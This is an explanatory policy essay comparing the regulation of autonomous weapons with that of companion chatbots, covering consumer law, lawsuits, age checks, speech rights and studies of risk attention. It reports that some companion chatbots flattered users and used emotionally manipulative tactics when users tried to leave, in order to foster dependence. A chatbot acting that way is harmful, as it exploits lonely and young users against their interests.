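Some evidence suggests that officials do not always follow internal guidance that is weaker than a directive. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later surveyed an official from each of ten military AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the proportions may not hold generally.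 But the division that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

Suppliers can set limits too, but the US government has resisted them. Liang reports that the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. In his memorandum, Trump tells agencies to make sure no company can block the use of an AI system their missions depend on. Anthropic's contract had been stricter than American policy, which permits fully autonomous weapons.

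Other armed forces also rely on internal policy. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", which is about as flexible as the American wording. The November 2026 talks in Geneva added no binding rule.

### The general law that covered chatbots

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every kind of business. The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

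- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

The rule on deception suits companion products fairly well, because their makers advertise benefits. Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) notes that Replika's marketing claimed it could improve users' emotional wellbeing. The FTC could demand evidence for a claim like that. Unfairness is harder to establish when the user is an adult, because the maker can answer that the user could have avoided any injury by deleting the app.

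The FTC has used section 5 against AI products. In 2025 it completed a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The company paid $193,000. That January the commission also referred a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, to the Department of Justice, citing risks to young users. But a referral is only a request to consider a case, and DoNotPay did not sell companionship. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, so it usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

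Data protection law produced the clearest early case against a companion chatbot. In February 2023, more than two years before California and New York passed their chatbot statutes, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika blocked in the country, citing risks to children. In April 2025 it fined the developer, Luka, €5 million. The Garante's announcement of the fine, *AI*, lists three main violations as of the date of the block. Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no way of checking users' ages, though it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante also ordered Luka to comply with the law and opened a second investigation, into how the company had trained its model. According to the announcement, an appeal is pending, so the fine is not yet final.

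Product liability is the third body of general law. Since the 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, chatbot makers have reason to expect lawsuits over design. Weapons manufacturers are much better protected. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot sued the maker of a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut after a crash at sea. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. American law also bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime. The family of someone killed by an autonomous weapon would therefore have little chance of winning damages in an American court.

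### Does general law come too late?

Critics of the second view reply that general law needs an identifiable violation, as Gondwe argued, and that it acts only after harm. The claim about harm is too strong. European data protection law requires companies to have a legal basis before they process anyone's data and to build safeguards into a product's design. The Garante did not have to prove that Replika had injured a child, and the FTC can act when an injury is only likely.

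The second half is more convincing. The Garante punished Luka for how it handled data and for its missing age checks, and none of the announced violations concerned emotional dependence. A company could correct all of them and still sell an app that encouraged lonely adults to withdraw from their friends. Data protection law applied to Replika because the app collects intimate information, which is only part of what worries people about it.

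Critics also point out that humanitarian law is general law that already applies to military AI. If the FTC Act counts as regulation of chatbots, the ban on attacking civilians must count as regulation of autonomous weapons. They are right, so military AI is far from unregulated. The second view can still claim that enforcement is weaker for military AI. A regulator, a state attorney general or an injured customer can take a chatbot company to court, and all of them are independent of it. Enforcement of humanitarian law depends mostly on each state's willingness to investigate its own forces. The International Criminal Court can sometimes step in, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members.

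### Whether anyone uses the consumer law

This argument holds only if officials and courts use consumer law against companion products. If they don't, the law protects users little more than an army's unpublished review protects civilians.

Regulators regularly enforce European data protection law. Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, lists 3,051 of them, and Luka's is the 74th largest. But Replika launched in 2017, and the Garante intervened almost five years after the EU's data protection regulation began to apply in May 2018. The fine followed 26 months later. Even then, the Garante's technical checks found that Replika's age verification was still deficient in several respects. The intervention interrupted a companion service in a whole country, and no outside body is known to have done as much to an autonomous weapon. But the intervention did not quickly make Replika comply.

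There has been less enforcement in the United States. Before 2025, general law had led to complaints and lawsuits about companion chatbots, but the FTC had not issued an order limiting how one could behave. The second view is therefore right about who can enforce the rules, but much less accurate about how well users of companion apps were protected in those years.

It is harder to check how well the military rules work. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09. The public cannot tell whether the Pentagon's senior reviewers have rejected several dangerous weapons or none.

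## Third view: different harms call for different instruments, and consumer AI for a light hand

Supporters of the third view think the contrast makes sense. They argue that governments need treaties to restrain weapons but can restrain chatbots with their own laws. They also argue that those laws should demand little, at least where adults are concerned. It is possible to accept one argument and reject the other, since domestic laws can also be strict, as they are for new medicines.

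### Why weapons lead to treaties

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons or hold back. For each state, the best outcome is being the only one with the weapons (4 points), followed by neither having them (3 points), both having them (2 points), and being the only one without them (1 point). Each cell below gives A's points and then B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
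|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both build and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A state that held back alone would weaken itself without ridding the world of the weapons.

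A treaty can help by penalizing states that build banned weapons. Suppose other countries catch a violator with probability *q*, and a violator that is caught loses *p* points, through sanctions for example. The average penalty for building is then *q* × *p* points. Building gains a state only 1 point whatever its rival does, so holding back becomes the better choice when *q* × *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4 points, inspectors would have to catch more than a quarter of violators. That may be hard with autonomous weapons, since a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

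The model also assumes that both states would prefer mutual restraint to a race. A state that expects to win may prefer the race, and then it has no reason to sign a treaty. This might be why the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules in Geneva.

The history of landmines only partly fits the model. In 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning antipersonnel mines even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out, so many governments were willing to give up a weapon that others kept. But in 2025, five members that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, moved to leave the treaty.

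States also want treaties because the victims of a foreign army can rarely get help from a court. Their own country's courts usually cannot hear a claim against another state for what its forces did in war. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. The attacking country's courts may also reject their claims, as American courts mostly do for combat deaths.

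### Why chatbots look different, and how far

Italy's order to block Replika protected Italian users whatever France or Germany did. If a safety rule benefits a state's own residents by 3 points and harms its economy by 1, the state gains 2 points by adopting it, even if no other state does. The regulator who can help injured users is also part of their own government.

American states have acted on this basis. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. The eight coordinated their suits, but each could have sued alone. Florida had already sued in June. The main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states also cite the models' sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree) and mimicry of human emotion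 as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent.

The contrast with weapons is weaker when the provider of a consumer AI product is abroad. American Action Forum's *AI Companions*, a 2025 policy paper, counts 337 companion apps that were earning money worldwide, 128 of them released that year. A regulator cannot easily pursue hundreds of small foreign developers, and a fine has little effect on a company with no assets in the country. But Apple and Google distribute most phone apps and do business almost everywhere, so a government can get an app off most phones by giving orders to those two companies. It has less power over websites, which people can reach through a virtual private network (VPN), and almost none over a freely available model that someone runs on a home computer.

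Competition also discourages governments from regulating consumer AI, though less than it does with weapons. American Action Forum warns that a patchwork of state laws could raise costs and put companies at a competitive disadvantage, and a government that fears losing an industry may wait for others to act first. But a company cannot escape California's chatbot law by moving to Texas, because the law protects users in California wherever the company is based.

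Countries can agree to a treaty on a consumer product when enough of the problem crosses borders. The World Health Organization's members adopted one on tobacco in 2003, partly because advertising and smuggling were undermining national laws. A treaty on companion chatbots could make sense if foreign apps came to cause much of the harm. At present, domestic law can reach the largest providers, so the argument that different harms call for different instruments seems mostly right. It explains why chatbots have no treaty, but it doesn't establish how strict a legislature should be.

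### What the light-touch camp wants

The fullest case for restraint comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. ITIF set out its objections in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) and expanded them in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Trade groups such as Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association have made similar objections to state bills. Some civil-liberties groups agree with parts of the case, especially on age checks, though they often oppose technology companies on other issues.

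Most of these critics want some rules. Ambrose writes that child suicides and violent shootings "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations". She supports parental controls, disclosure of paid content, standards for AI that offers licensed professional services, and rules for conversations in which a child talks about suicide. She opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits, warning labels and bans for minors. She also tells policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy" or spread an "addiction" narrative.

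### Adults who choose their company

ITIF complains that many state bills look only at the risks of AI companions, although adults use them too and can benefit. A companion is available at three in the morning, when a lonely person may have nobody to call. It lets users try out sides of their personality that they would hide from people they know, and it can help them process their emotions. American Action Forum cites studies in which companions relieved loneliness. On this view, if an adult finds the relationship worthwhile, officials should not decide that it is the wrong kind.

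The best reply is that consent is weak where the maker designs the product to foster attachment. American Action Forum itself describes Harvard Business School research which found that many companion chatbots used emotionally manipulative tactics when a user tried to say goodbye, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or carrying on as if the user had not said it. Megan Garcia (2025), the mother of Sewell Setzer, told the US Senate that the chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Someone who downloads an app for amusement has not clearly agreed to any of this, and the attachment may be strong by the time they notice it.

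A companion app can respond when a particular user tries to leave, and a novelist cannot do that when a reader puts the book down. This weakens the defense that novelists and filmmakers also want their audiences to become attached. The reply about consent is therefore a good reason to forbid specific tactics, such as the ones at goodbye, but it doesn't justify taking companions away from adults. ITIF concedes some of this, calling limits on virtual reward systems that keep people online much more reasonable than bans, since such features can resemble gambling and children may not see that the app is manipulating them. If those features are objectionable, a chatbot that pleads with its user to stay should be too.

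### Definitions that catch tutors and assistants

Critics think legislators often define poorly which chatbots a law covers. According to American Action Forum, industry leaders objected that California's definition of a companion chatbot would include many products that are not really companions. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* makes a similar objection to the GUARD Act, a 2025 federal bill that would keep AI companions from minors. The bill covers any chatbot that "produces expressive content or responses not fully predetermined by the developer", which Public Knowledge reads as barring people under 18 from almost every chatbot, including ones they use to study. The group adds that companies would then be largely free to treat adult users as they liked.

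Vague duties raise a similar worry. A North Carolina bill would have given chatbot platforms a "duty of loyalty" to their users. ITIF argues that no case law defines the phrase, so companies afraid of lawsuits might restrict their products for everyone. But courts have made a similarly vague duty workable before, by defining "reasonable care" in negligence law case by case. That took a long time, and companies lacked clear guidance in the meantime.

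A definition can also be too narrow. A law limited to dedicated companion apps would miss the many people who use ChatGPT for company. How broad the definition should be probably depends on what the law requires. A duty to show a crisis line to someone who mentions suicide can apply to every chatbot, because it would be a very small burden even on a homework tutor. A ban on minors needs a much narrower definition, since it would exclude a large part of the tutor's users.

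Public Knowledge also worries about the effect on developers who release their models for anyone to use. Under the AI LEAD Act, another federal bill of 2025, a developer could be liable for harm that its model caused in somebody else's product. A few volunteers could not survive such a suit the way OpenAI can. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by putting the duty on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, which Public Knowledge also prefers.

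### What age checks cost

A site cannot identify its child users without also checking its adults. Every user may have to show an identity document or have their face scanned, and on a companion app this could connect a real name to conversations about sex or despair. Such records can leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government identity documents through a contractor that handled age appeals. ITIF points out that children can also get around the checks with a VPN or a parent's details.

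Some critics expect age checks to spread. Molly Buckley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, recalls in an article on Techdirt's *age estimation* page that supporters of the first age-check laws promised to target only adult content. In 2026 several states were considering bills to keep young people off social media entirely.

Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead. Parents would mark a child's account when they set up a phone or tablet, and the device would pass the flag to apps and websites, which would have to block the child from age-restricted material. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbot companies would collect no extra data. But the flag is voluntary, so it would not protect children whose parents never switch it on, and they may well include the children who most need protection.

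Rules for minors are hard to enforce without some age check, because children can lie when a platform simply asks their age. As a compromise, Public Knowledge would accept an age check for erotic chatbots but give minors a safer version of everything else. Guessing someone's age wrong would then do less harm, so a less intrusive check might be enough.

American courts have not settled how far such laws can go. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages. Judges have disagreed about social media since then, sometimes within the same court:

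- In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio's law restricting minors. Mike Masnick, on Techdirt's *netchoice* page, accused the judges of falling for a moral panic.
- MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reported that same month that a judge had blocked Nebraska's rules on age checks and parental consent. He let stand a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account.
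- In the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026), decided in August, two of three judges rejected a lower court's finding that Tennessee's age-check law threatened technology companies with no irreparable harm.

None of these rulings concerned chatbots. An age check for a general assistant would probably be harder to defend than one for a pornography site, because most of what it would keep from children is lawful and useful.

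### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how the government may regulate speech. If it protects a chatbot's words, a law that restricts those words has to pass a demanding test, and a lawsuit over them may have to as well.

Character Technologies relied on this in *Garcia*, the case over Sewell Setzer's death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold that the Character A.I. LLM's output is speech" (an LLM is a large language model). Goldman (2025) points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that she added "at this stage", which left her free to change her mind later. Tech Justice Law Project, the group that brought the suit, reads the order as saying that the outputs are not protected speech. The summary in *District Court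 Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, by the law firm Akin Gump, more accurately reports only that the judge declined to decide. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

The argument against protecting AI output as speech is based on intent. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that language models produce text by statistical methods, without a human purpose behind it. It compared this with copyright law, which doesn't protect works that no human created. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* takes a similar position.

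Those who favour First Amendment protection for chatbot output focus on the people who make and use chatbots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued in a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology that the output can reflect those people's choices. EFF warns that without protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. The free-speech organisation FIRE makes the related argument that courts have regularly extended the First Amendment to new media. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, points out that the Supreme Court has protected video games, where much of the content comes from the player's interaction with the program.

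The argument from listeners' rights does not depend on whether a machine can speak. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) bases it on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). In that case the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign governments that sent it may have had no First Amendment rights. A chatbot has no such rights, but its user might still have a right to read what it produces.

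Without limits, this would protect almost any product that produces words, and Garcia would have lost. Dobson Santiago therefore proposes protecting the ideas in the output but not the way a company built the system. A family could sue a company for releasing a sexualised chatbot to minors without safeguards, but a claim about an idea the chatbot expressed would face ordinary First Amendment scrutiny. He admits the line is hardest to draw in the most important cases. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective regardless of its label, but if a chatbot uses manipulative language to hold a lonely teenager's attention, the defect is the language itself.

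Other rulings give only hints. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false story from ChatGPT. She applied the rules that protect publishers, as if the output were speech, but did not discuss whether it was. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), he held that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' own interests, not free speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objected that he had protected the decision to block speech but not the decision to recommend it. Companion chatbots also adapt to their users, so lawyers may try to extend the ruling to them, but composing a sentence is closer to speech than choosing which post comes next.

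In September 2026 another judge declined to block Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He stressed the state's interest in preventing harm, but that doesn't settle whether AI output is speech.

The next answer may come from a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. The widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what he planned. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October she told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit. No ruling on that defence seems to have appeared by early December,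 and *Garcia* remains the most direct decision on chatbots.

Even a win for the companies would leave room for regulation, as Lyons accepts. American courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain facts, so a notice that the user is talking to a machine would probably survive. North Carolina's proposed notice, that chatbots are "incapable of experiencing emotions such as love or lust", is more debatable and so more vulnerable. A rule that forbade a chatbot to tell an adult "I love you" would be hard to defend in court. These limits are American, so they give European governments no legal reason to hold back. But they support the third view in one respect, because no constitutional right of this kind protects an army's choice of weapons.

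### Whether this is a moral panic

ITIF notes that people raised much the same concerns about television, video games and social media as they now raise about AI companions. Comic books show what can go wrong. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a US Senate subcommittee that they contributed to juvenile delinquency, and publishers adopted a strict code to head off legislation. Decades later the researcher Carol Tilley went through his papers and found that he had distorted and invented some of his evidence. Ambrose, who counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, thinks legislators are repeating the mistakes they made with social media.

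This argument applies the first view's theory of attention to chatbots themselves. Kuran and Sunstein's account of how alarm spreads could describe the reaction to a few teenagers' deaths as easily as the reaction to Love Canal. Some people think drama has drawn lawmakers away from chatbots, and others think it has driven them to regulate chatbots too hastily, but both groups rely on the same mechanism.

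But past false alarms are only weak evidence about a new product. People were also alarmed about cigarettes, and they were right. People can panic about a real danger. Unlike comics and television, companion chatbots answer the child, remember what the child said and can encourage a plan. Legislators could reasonably start with duties that are cheap to meet and easy to repeal, and ask for better evidence before they ban anything.

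Ambrose would also rely on industry best practices, but recent events at Character.AI give reason to doubt that approach. In late 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, although no law required it to. By October 2026 it was in bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) announced that 40 attorneys general had asked for protections for users in any sale of the business. They were worried about the private conversations the company had stored and feared that a buyer could reverse the restrictions on minors.

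## Does attention to dramatic risks take it away from everyday ones?

When lawmakers give more attention to dramatic dangers, everyday harms get less only if the two compete for something scarce, such as a committee's hearing days. If diplomats and defence committees deal with weapons while consumer officials deal with chatbots, a government could work on weapons for years without taking time away from chatbots.

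In 2023 critics said that talk of AI destroying humanity drew attention away from everyday risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people discuss risk in public, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A House of Lords committee in Britain thought such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on international digital policy. The committee's list of near-term security risks included cyberattacks and terrorist content, so immediate risks can also be dramatic.

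### What federal documents cover

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured which economic sectors and AI risks American lawmakers and officials write about. They used 684 federal documents on AI, including bills, statutes and executive orders, whose last major step fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored each document on 14 sectors and 24 kinds of risk. A document that gave a subject a few sentences at most counted as mentioning it. A document counted as covering a subject in depth only if it explicitly described measures or obligations, usually over several sentences for a sector or at least a paragraph for a risk.

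| Kind | Subject | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | National security | 415 | 282 |
| Sector | Information | 310 | 139 |
| Sector | Health care and social assistance | 170 | 67 |
| Risk | Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Risk | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Risk | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Risk | Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
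| Risk | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |

More documents mention national security than any other sector. It has about 2.4 times as many mentions as health care and social assistance, the sector closest to care AI, and more than four times as many documents cover it in depth. Taken alone, these figures strongly support the first view.

Health care is a poor stand-in for companion apps, though. The study uses the standard North American industry classification, which would probably put the maker of a companion app in the information sector. That sector comes much closer to national security, but it also includes broadcasters, publishers and telephone companies.

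### Counting risks instead of sectors

The gap shrinks when one counts risks. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm come up in 112 documents and overreliance in 82, which is a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. Among documents that go into depth the ratio is 2 to 1, or 48 against 24. (The study's appendix prints the descriptions of the weapons and fraud categories under each other's labels, but the labels match the counts in the main text.)

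The two counts differ so much because a document counts toward a sector if it mentions that sector for any reason, but counts toward a risk only if it discusses the danger itself. Only 112 documents in the whole collection discuss the weapons category, so at most 27% of the 415 that mention national security do. The rest mention national security in some other connection. The collection includes an act to train government purchasing staff in AI.

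Both risk categories combine different risks. The weapons category includes malware and nerve agents as well as lethal autonomous weapons. The overreliance category includes trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency as well as emotional dependence on AI and inappropriate relationships with it. The counts therefore don't show how many documents deal specifically with autonomous weapons or companion chatbots.

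Drama also explains the rest of the table poorly. Privacy and fraud are everyday harms, and both come up more often than weapons. AI that pursues its own goals is a common film plot, yet fewer than half as many documents mention it as mention overreliance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which produced the scores, suggests that coverage may depend partly on how directly a risk fits established regulatory concepts. This seems the better explanation. Officials have dealt with privacy, fraud and computer security for decades and know how to write rules on them, but few have had to write one about a person's attachment to a product.

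### How far to trust the counts

The collection mixes proposals with enacted law and gives every document equal weight, so a narrow bill that never passed counts as much as a major executive order. It also groups documents that promote military AI with those that restrain it. An order to get AI to the army sooner mentions national security just as a limit on autonomous weapons does, and it can count as covering the sector in depth if it sets out detailed obligations. Much of the attention to national security may therefore come from documents that promote military AI rather than regulate it.

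The collection leaves out most general law, including statutes like the Federal Trade Commission Act and most health care law, because its compilers chose documents that deal directly with AI. Hung and colleagues warn that a sector with few documents in the collection may still be well regulated by other means. The collection also leaves out state laws, including the first American chatbot statutes, and its compilers could not include classified defence documents.

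The scoring is fairly rough. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that keeps the archive, researchers chose Claude after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model tended to mark documents as covering a subject when they only contained language about governance. Such an error could not easily produce the gap between 415 and 170, but it could more easily produce the gap between 112 and 82.

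### How coverage compares with experts' ratings

Hung and colleagues also asked whether coverage went where experts saw the greatest need. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5.

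To compare a rating *v* with coverage, Hung and colleagues converted it to a scale from 0 to 1 by calculating (*v* − 1)/4. They then subtracted *S*, the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, the experts gave finance a 5 for vulnerability to fraud, which converts to 1. Only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

A second version accounts for depth by replacing *S* with √(*S* × *D*′), where *D*′ = 0.1 + 0.9*D*. Among the documents that mention both the risk and the sector, *D* is the proportion that go into depth. A sector with a share of 60% would score 0.57 if half of those documents went into depth, but 0.34 if a tenth did. The researchers combined the gaps for all 24 risks into one figure per sector, with a formula that gives large gaps extra weight.

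By mentions alone, finance had the widest gap between attention and vulnerability of any sector. With depth of coverage included, finance and health care had the widest gaps, but national security also got much less attention than its vulnerability rating would suggest. This measure therefore shows a shortfall both in national security, which is supposed to get too much attention, and in a sector that is supposed to get too little. Hung and colleagues say the figures are good only for ranking sectors, since nobody knows what share of documents would be enough.

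The ratings also don't answer this question, because they measure how much a sector could suffer from AI, not how much harm its use of AI could do to others. An expert might call national security extremely vulnerable because hackers could break into military networks. That rating would not cover the civilians an autonomous weapon might kill, since they are not part of the national security sector.

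When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to name the three risks that worried them most over the next five years, 26.8% chose cyberattacks and weapons, more than chose any other risk. Overreliance came eighth, and it ranked 20th of 24 when the experts estimated how severe the harm would be. They put the chance that cyberattacks and weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths, at 21% if nobody took further precautions. Lawmakers who write more about weapons than about emotional dependence are therefore ranking the two as these experts do. In Slovic's studies of dread risk, by contrast, the public and the experts disagreed sharply about nuclear power.

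But some of the same influences may have affected the experts too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people concerned about AI may have been more likely to take part, and that participants may have found security harms easier to picture than gradual social change. The severity scale had ten headings, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but none for loneliness or mental health. A suicide would count as physical harm, but a slow withdrawal from friends would be hard to place under any heading. The low rank of overreliance is therefore not good evidence that it does little harm.

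### Whether frightening headlines crowd out other worries

These figures measure how much attention each subject gets, but not whether one takes attention from the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that directly on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans.

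Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Others read headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

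The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Belief that AI could cause one rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the headlines affected ratings of present harms. The adjusted P value accounts for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they treat a result as more than chance.

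| What people rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
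| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the changes is negative, though most should be if the headlines had distracted people. It just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The only change that clearly meets the threshold is an increase in concern. Participants also thought present harms more likely than existential ones. These results do not prove that distraction never happens. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

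One problem with applying this result to weapons and chatbots is that public concern isn't scarce in the way legislative time is. Someone can rate two dangers at nine out of ten, but a committee that spends a morning on one can't spend the same morning on the other. Legislators also have few staff who understand AI, and party leaders have limited time for votes. The public could therefore be equally worried about both dangers while its representatives addressed only one.

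The other problem is that stories about extinction are only a proxy for stories about weapons. Extinction stories are about speculative future systems that nobody can control, while autonomous weapons already exist and belong to particular armies. Extinction stories are also often about the companies that make chatbots. They might make readers more suspicious of everything those companies sell, which could explain why concern about present harms rose in the first experiment. A report about a drone might not have this effect, so stories about weapons might distract people more than stories about extinction do. The experiments did not test this, because nobody in them read about weapons alone.

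### What the news covers

News coverage is more limited than worry because editors have limited reporters and front-page space. Coverage also starts many of the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, analysed 12,385 English-language articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa that described harms from AI. They used the same classification of risks as Hung and colleagues, but only its seven broad groups. The group that includes overreliance was the least common, at 9.3% of articles. The share for malicious use, the group that includes weapons, ranged from 31% of articles in the United States to 39% in Australia.

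This looks like the pattern the first view predicts, but malicious use also includes fraud and political disinformation, and weapons may be a small part of it. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the largest group in the American articles, at 37%, and it includes undramatic subjects such as lower-quality jobs and energy use. The overreliance group is mixed too. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about doctors who accept an AI system's output too readily, while right-leaning ones wrote more about loneliness and the loss of human connection, so companion chatbots can account for only part of the 9.3%.

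In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, the same researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted a wider collection of 16,312 articles from 27 countries into different categories. About half the articles dealt with societal risks, mostly economic effects and deception. What they called cognitive risks, including overreliance and emotional harm, appeared in 14.2% of the articles, and existential risks in 7.2%. Existential risks were therefore covered about half as often as cognitive ones, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that doomsday stories dominate the news.

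These percentages are approximate. In the 27-country study, the language model that sorted the harms scored 0.60 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, though the published results cover only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. Neither study has a separate category for autonomous weapons. Both exclude paywalled articles and end in October 2024, before most of the reporting on lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Coverage of companion chatbots has probably grown a good deal since then.

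### What state committees wrote about

American states do not negotiate weapons treaties or run the Pentagon, so they offer a rough idea of what lawmakers discuss when they are not responsible for weapons. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined reports from 18 committees that state legislatures or governors had asked to study AI. Overreliance on AI appeared in 27% of the reports, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 16%. (The paper's text also gives 13% for weapons, but no whole number of reports out of 18 would produce that figure.) None of the reports mentioned AI that pursues its own goals.

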